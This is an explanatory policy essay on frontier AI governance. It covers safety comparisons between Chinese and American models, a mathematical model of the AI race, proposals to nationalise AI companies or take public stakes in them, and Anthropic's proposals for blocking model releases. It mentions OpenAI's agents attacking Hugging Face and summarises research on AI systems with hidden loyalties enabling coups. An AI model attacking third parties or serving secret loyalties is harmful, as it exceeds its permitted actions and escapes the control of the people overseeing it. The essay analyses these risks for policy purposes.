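The results look different on politically sensitive questions, which Chinese regulators test most carefully. When CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking such questions, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. Training text may explain part of the gap, since much Chinese writing has already passed through censorship. Still, the gap fits the view that companies meet a duty where officials check and do less elsewhere. A law requiring tests for hacking or pathogen risks might be just as effective.

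The DeepSeek comparison has serious limits. The American government ran it and announced it as a victory, with Commerce Secretary Lutnick saying the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates". Bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 94 to 8 per cent, but differences in money or experience might. American developers had spent longer selling to large companies, which have their own reasons to demand strong safeguards. The test is also more than a year old.

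Comparing safeguards is harder for newer models. When UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, they tested the closed American models with safeguards off, so the results compare only hacking ability. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test of exploiting flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 therefore had less hacking ability for its weak safeguards to restrain. These scores don't show whether a stronger model with good safeguards is more or less dangerous to the public than a weaker one with poor safeguards.

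Scorecards cover more of what companies do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks experts to grade developers on areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta got a D, as did China's Z.ai and DeepSeek, while Alibaba got a D−. Meta and Anthropic are subject to the same American laws, so those laws can't explain the difference in their grades. A company's leaders and their view of what its customers and staff will accept seem to matter more.

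These grades also favour companies that publish a lot, so a careless developer with good documents might score better than a careful one that says little. OpenAI got its C+ seven months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

That attack is a problem for the claim that legal duties work, because California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both already applied to OpenAI. But a law can reduce accidents without preventing all of them, and the EU couldn't fine developers until August 2026. Researchers also can't compare OpenAI with and without the laws, because the company trains under all of them at once. OpenAI now supports a stricter duty than either law imposes. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company published this during its second pause, so its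 own accidents are a more likely explanation for its support than California's fines.

Without the existing laws, the most careful developers would probably behave much as they do now. The laws could have more effect on companies like those graded D, but confirming this would take several more years of scores and incident reports. Companies with weak safeguards also sometimes take precautions without being asked, as Moonshot apparently did when it cut the hacking data from K3.1 Pro.

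### Do controls speed up a race?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) gives a simple mathematical model of the problem. Two teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the higher value of ability minus s wins. The leader's ability exceeds the follower's by L.

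A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a safe victory by the other team at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know all this and the leader chooses s. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − L, and that victory is worth about s − L to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will therefore cut corners if

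s − L > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > L/e.

The leader can't raise safety above L/e without provoking the follower, so it chooses L/e, or 1 if L/e is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the world has a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If a chip control doubles the lead to 0.4, safety rises to 0.8. But if the control also doubles enmity, to 1, safety stays at 0.4.

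Supporters and critics of export controls are therefore both describing real effects, and the argument depends on which effect is larger. Competition at home also matters a great deal in the model because L is the lead over the nearest rival of any nationality. A longer American lead over China does little for safety while two American companies are nearly tied.

The paper's model is too simple to predict actual policy. Real companies don't know their exact lead, and they compete over many AI systems instead of one. Their uncertainty about the lead may be fortunate, because teams in the model take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. That would be a reason to be cautious about publishing precise estimates of the lead, though it's hard to see how governments could set sensible rules without them.

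The controls may have raised enmity between the United States and China. In response to American pressure, China has threatened countermeasures, limited purchases of Nvidia chips and drafted a list of AI technologies that its companies may not export. But the two governments kept talking, including in Chengdu in July 2026, and Amodei welcomes steps that the White House took in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and the steps towards a hotline suggest that a government can do both to some extent.

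The hotline between the two governments is modest evidence on this question. It lets each side tell the other about an accident, but it doesn't oblige anyone to train more slowly. The governments agreed on it after the United States had relaxed its policy on H200 sales, and the stricter rule on rented chips came two months later.

The race would exist without the controls. In 2017, five years before the first American restrictions on AI chips, China published a national plan to lead the world in AI, and American companies have strong commercial reasons to race one another. The controls probably sped up China's effort to replace Nvidia, but there is much less reason to think they made American developers hurry. If anything, a longer American lead weakens the argument that a company can't slow down because China would overtake it.

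Lifland's group proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Inspectors could help verify such a deal by counting chips. Export controls make that harder in one respect, because when Chinese developers move from Nvidia to Huawei, they use more chips whose production and sale American officials can't easily track.

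## Should advanced AI be treated as a strategic national asset?

Export rules, testing agreements and contracts leave AI developers in private hands. In 2026 President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive each raised the idea of giving the American public a stake in them, and some writers wanted the state to take them over completely. These proposals rest on the view that advanced AI is a strategic national asset, something a state may claim a special right to protect, direct or own because its security or wealth depends on it. People who share this view can still want very different things from the government.

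### From guarding a company to owning it

A government that only wants to protect Cedar, the hypothetical developer, can warn it about spies and help it guard its weights, while Cedar still decides what to train and sell. An agency can influence Cedar through contract terms. Cedar can refuse the terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's, but it could lose the agency as a customer. If the government buys shares in Cedar, its influence depends on the votes that come with them. A national project would put researchers and chips from several companies under one plan, perhaps with Cedar as a contractor. If the government owned Cedar outright, officials would appoint its managers.

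| Form | What changes for the developer | Who can check the state |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from theft | More security and reporting duties | The company, if it may decline the help; Congress |
| Steering by contract | Access duties, and safety duties if the buyer asks for them | The company, by refusing or suing; courts |
| Shares | Nothing automatically; more if the shares carry a veto | Other shareholders; courts; Congress |
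| One national project | Strict security duties; the project's leaders set the safety rules | Congressional committees and inspectors with security clearance |
| Full ownership | Officials can set duties by internal order | Congress, voters, and a regulator if it is separate from the owner |

Combining AI development into a single project and placing it under state ownership are separate choices. The US government has owned two rival nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, since 1952, and it could similarly own several competing AI developers.

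State ownership could also remove existing duties. The Constitution generally stops states from regulating the federal government's own operations, so California's SB 53 might no longer apply to a federally owned Cedar. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Congress could write replacements, but unless they were in place when the state took over, the developer would lose some of its present obligations.

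### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a better guide to what state ownership involves than the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and which supporters of a national AI project often use as a comparison. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, with five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The commission took over the army's bomb programme on 1 January 1947.

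The Act made the commission the owner of all the country's fissionable material, such as plutonium, and of nearly every plant that could produce it. It exempted research plants too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. This exemption worked rather like a modern compute threshold. Private owners could keep uranium ore but needed a licence to transfer it.

The secrecy rules went further than the property rules. Information about making weapons or fissionable material was "restricted data" from the moment anyone discovered it until the commission released it. Disclosing it could bring the death penalty in the worst cases. Congress set up a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the commission, which had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

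Private organisations still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel.

The comparison between AI and the atomic bomb is weakest on ownership. By 1946 the government had already paid for the bomb plants, so Congress was mainly deciding which officials would run them. AI developers belong to private investors, who valued OpenAI alone at $852 billion in March 2026. The government was also the bomb's only customer, whereas businesses use AI for ordinary work, and the same model that drafts a company's letters may be able to break into its network.

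Secrecy would also be harder to maintain. Unlike plutonium, model weights can be copied, so a thief can take them and leave the originals in place. Chinese developers publish models that are only months behind the best American ones, so much of the relevant knowledge would remain public despite an American secrecy law. Chips are more like fissionable material, because a state can count and own them.

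The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects to the comparison for a different reason. It argues that AI companies invoke the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme to win unconditional government support, and that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country more competitive.

### The Intel stake of 2025

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It would receive 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, which was below the market price. Of the $8.9 billion, $5.7 billion came from grants the government had awarded Intel under the CHIPS Act but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for defence. Intel therefore gave up the stake for money it had largely expected to receive anyway. In exchange, the government dropped its claims to recover another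 $2.2 billion in grants it had already paid, or to share in profits from them.

The government's shares in Intel imposed hardly any duties on the company. The government got no board seat and no special access to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A separate warrant constrains Intel more, because it lets the government buy another 5 per cent of the company at $20 a share if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its chip-manufacturing business. Intel can still sell the factories, but the warrant may then cost its shareholders money. A similar warrant could penalise an AI developer for releasing a model without testing it, though officials would have to negotiate that term.

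Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) mentions the government's stakes in US Steel and Intel. US Steel gave the government a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving jobs abroad but carries no right to profits. A golden share in an AI company, with a veto over model releases, would do more for safety than billions of dollars in ordinary shares, though it would give one politician a great deal of power.

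The Intel deal is a poor guide to a deal with OpenAI because the government was holding money that Intel wanted. The government also judges whether AI models are safe for the public, which it doesn't have to do for Intel's processors, and it would judge OpenAI's models differently if it owned part of the company.

### From a 5 per cent gift to a 50 per cent tax

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had already discussed the idea privately with administration officials, and that he took it to Sanders and leaders of both parties in early June. That week Trump said his administration was discussing arrangements in which the public "essentially becomes a partner" of AI companies. He expected people to like AI better if they benefited from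 its success.

Trump also said that he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics, a remark the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes with alarm in *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. But Sanders's plan is much larger. On 18 June he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make companies pay a one-time tax of half their stock to a public fund. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year.

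The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related receipts. These include receipts from data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, so the tax would cover many companies that train no frontier models. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate it from their AI work. That would be far too short for Google, which uses AI throughout its search engine, advertising and cloud businesses.

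A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from a list supplied by Congress, with no more than four from one party and one seat reserved for an expert in AI safety. With half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder resolution but would need another shareholder's support to pass one. Shareholders don't normally vote on whether to release a model, so the commission would have to influence releases through the directors it helped elect.

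There is also a tension between paying dividends and keeping control. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. If the companies paid no dividends to the fund, it could raise that money only by selling shares or borrowing. Selling 5 per cent of its holding every year would reduce its share of the companies after ten years to

50% × 0.95^10 ≈ 30%.

At the start of July, the Financial Times reported OpenAI's proposal that every leading American developer put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* puts OpenAI's contribution at about $42.6 billion. The Next Web (2026) explains that the companies would donate the shares. Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the intended participants, but Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any would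 agree and that the deal might need an act of Congress.

Vice President Vance said Trump supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies and preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. But Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned against government equity in the companies (Ma, 2026), and Mike Bloomberg had joined the critics by late July (Roytburg, 2026).

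The talks have apparently not led to any transfer of shares. Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first.

### The case for taking over, and the legal obstacle

The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He points out that some of the companies' own researchers think it might kill everyone, but they keep building it. The public can't see inside the laboratories, so it can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or a way to raise the share price. He thinks the owners shouldn't be left in charge in either case.

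Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict that their products will destroy millions of livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the state should step in if investors turn away. They observe that both companies began as safer alternatives to corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives. Altman has said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", as destinyland reports in *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

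In a later preface to his column *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) rules out any compensation for the owners and names the Defense Production Act as the means of taking over. The Act does not authorize such a seizure. It once let the president requisition property, but the government had to pay, and Congress let that power expire in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Fifth Amendment also requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

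Congress would therefore have to pass a new law, and seizing a company without payment would very probably fail in court. Sanders's bill calls the transfer a tax to avoid payment, and judges would have to decide whether a tax of half a company is a taking. A bankrupt developer would be much easier to nationalise, because its owners might welcome the offer.

The best-known case against all of this is Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft", and rejects both. His main argument is that markets are a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance which designs and uses of AI will turn out best, so many companies should try different ones and let the bad ones fail. If the government owned part of the industry, officials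 would instead choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and they would be tempted to favour their friends. He prefers to address concerns about safety or jobs through general regulations and broad taxes.

This is persuasive as an account of how useful products emerge, but less so about catastrophic risk, because companies in a market discover mistakes by making them, and buyers reward the developer that releases first. However, Thierer's alternatives don't depend on markets to ensure safety, since he accepts general regulation.

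Some socialists also oppose nationalisation. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that employers want AI to make labour cheaper and concentrate power, and that a public owner would inherit a technology built for those purposes. Ackerman could answer that a public owner can at least decide to build something else, but he would still need to explain why a government that demanded AI without limits on surveillance would choose differently once it owned the company.

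### Can an owner regulate itself?

Developers already largely regulate themselves, since laws such as SB 53 let them write their own safety frameworks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier? Not Dario Amodei*, Karpf (2026) questions whether anyone should trust them to do this. He notes that Anthropic's chief executive wants the industry to slow down at a time when his own company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A state owner wouldn't depend on quarterly revenue and could withhold a dangerous model indefinitely.

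But a state that owns shares also has money at risk. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake would give the government a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If blocking a release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a fund with a 5 per cent stake would lose about $4.3 billion, which a government could ignore. Under Sanders's plan, a fall of a tenth across the industry would cost the fund $700 billion and take about $100 off every American's annual payment, and voters would complain to their members of Congress.

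In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) think AI executives support giving up stock because they expect favourable policy worth more than the stock. The paper suggests taxing the energy AI companies use and building public AI models to compete with private ones.

The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest. After 1954 it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics accused it of neglecting safety in favor of promotion. Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. By then the joint congressional committee that was supposed to oversee the commission had become one of its chief supporters, and Congress abolished the committee a few years later.

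Supporters of public ownership can reply that Congress should learn from this and separate the owner from the regulator at the start. Sanders's bill doesn't, because the commissioners who vote the shares must pursue both public safety and financial solvency. A separate regulator would be an improvement, but it would also weaken the safety case for nationalisation, since the safety would come from the regulator, which could oversee a private company just as well. It might oversee a private company better, because a fine on a state-owned developer only moves public money from one account to another.

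### One project or several?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the laboratories might work with the government as defence contractors do, rather than be bought by it, with their core researchers moved to a secure site. He argued that a start-up could not protect such a technology from Chinese spies and should not control it, and that only a government could secure a lead long enough to spend some months on safety.

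Parts of this forecast look accurate at the end of 2026. Security agencies test unreleased models, the Pentagon has threatened to compel a developer, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, says he has been telling other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026). But there is no national project, and American companies still race one another.

The best reason to have a single project is that it would end that domestic race. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the rivals. Suppose the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of another American company and 0.3 ahead of the best Chinese one, with enmity of 0.5 in both cases. It chooses safety of only 0.2. If the American companies merge, their nearest rival is the Chinese company, and safety rises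 to 0.6. Even if the merger doubles enmity with the Chinese company to 1, safety is 0.3, which is still higher than before the merger.

Those numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the follower can only race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if the United States began an openly national effort to build AI that could dominate other countries, China would do more than race. It might steal the models, sabotage the training runs through cyberattacks, or in the extreme case bomb the data centres. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. A huge, secret government complex would be hard to defend against such attacks, partly because it would be easy to find.

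Aschenbrenner's side can fairly reply that China would fear a private American company with the same abilities almost as much. But ownership still affects what rivals believe about a model's purpose, and a project that the president announces as a bid for supremacy is harder to pause than a company's product.

The merged project might also use its advantages to develop AI faster. A project that combined OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have three times as much compute as the average of the three. Its leaders could use the extra chips for safety research, or to train a model three times as large.

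Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They found the overall effect on racing unclear, because a single project would reduce competition within the West but might increase it with China. They tentatively opposed centralisation, mostly because it would concentrate power. That seems right, because the case for one project depends on how its leaders would use their lead, which nobody can guarantee.

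### Secrecy, spies and the people in charge

The state is better than a start-up at some kinds of security. It can investigate employees' backgrounds, run networks with no outside connection and use its own intelligence services to find spies. Even Anthropic has had to delay its next model, partly to improve the security of its weights.

The Manhattan Project had armed guards and isolated towns, but spies at Los Alamos still passed its designs to Moscow. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. A government AI project would also be a more attractive target for spies than any one company. Aschenbrenner could reply, probably correctly, that the spies would have succeeded sooner and more often without the guards.

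Outside scrutiny would suffer more. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable 5, SecureBio got OpenAI to repair a model before its release, and British testers discovered how well GPT-6.2 Astra could attack a network. In a classified project, all of them would need permission to examine the models and separate permission to publish their findings. Officials can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to withhold documents on human radiation experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

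Supporters of secrecy can offer cleared inspectors and private reports to Congress. These help, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had both access and staff, and it still ended up defending the Atomic Energy Commission, which it was supposed to oversee.

The most serious danger is that the project's leaders could use it to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explain that coups have so far needed the help of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who might refuse, but highly capable AI could do their jobs. The paper describes three risks: the systems might be loyal to one leader, they might have secret loyalties, or a small group might have exclusive access to the most powerful abilities. A single secret project makes all three easier to bring about.

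Private companies also carry this risk, since a chief executive could train a model to obey only him. But when there are several developers, the others have similar tools and the state can investigate. The paper recommends setting rules on whom AI may obey, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and sharing access more widely. A government could adopt these measures for its own projects, but that would depend on its leaders accepting limits on themselves.

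Some things are worth keeping secret whoever owns the company, particularly model weights, unpatched software flaws and exact instructions for attacks. Summaries of test results, the number of serious incidents and the names of the people who can give a model orders need much less protection. The state can guard the dangerous details without hiding this other information, and it doesn't need to own the company to do so.

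### A power to block releases

In June 2026, Amodei proposed keeping companies private but letting the government stop a dangerous model. He compared AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model doesn't meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published that month covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a report on these risks at least every six months and pay for regular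 checks by an independent evaluator, who could publicly disagree with them.

One option is to let a government agency act if a developer hasn't published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

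The framework also suggests limits on the agency. It might have to ask a court to impose these measures, and it might be barred from acting on its own assessment of a risk. All developers with equally capable models would get the same treatment. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon seems to have influenced these limits, although the framework came out before or around the time of the export order, depending on the day in June. Whatever prompted them, the limits address a real danger, because a president could use the power to block unsafe models to punish a company for annoying him.

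In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft was noticeably weaker than the framework. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the bill's main terms.

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
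| Evaluators | Standards, and possibly licences | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Grounds for blocking a model | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | An agency, possibly through a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
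| State AI laws | Congress may override them only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework | Federal law overrides those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The difference would matter if Cedar released its pathogen model without an evaluation. Under the June option, the missing evaluation alone could justify stopping further releases. Under the October draft, Commerce would have to prove to a judge that the model posed an imminent risk of mass harm, and the judge would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm Cedar, its users and the public. Hashim cites Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available.

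The draft's figure of 50 deaths is a threshold for an emergency block. It doesn't make smaller disasters legal, so Ackerman isn't quite fair to mock the draft for letting a model kill up to 50 people. But the threshold matters more than it otherwise would, because the draft would stop other agencies from suspending a model and, Hashim reports, would also stop state courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk.

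TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion in damage* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After several days of criticism, Anthropic called the wording of the section on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim says the draft has better provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research than the rival FRONTIER Act.

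The June version is the better answer to the problem nationalisation is meant to solve. It lets the state stop a dangerous release without acquiring a financial reason to allow it, and the company can challenge the decision in court. It wouldn't satisfy people who mainly want to share the wealth, but taxes can do that. Its weakness is that the agency might have to wait for an evaluator to find the danger. Letting the agency briefly suspend a model in an emergency on its own evidence, with a judge reviewing the decision within days, would deal with this.

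On 30 November, Amodei returned to the subject with a wider set of legislative principles, including a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds its successors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. The next Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats will control both houses from January, as *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) notes. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.
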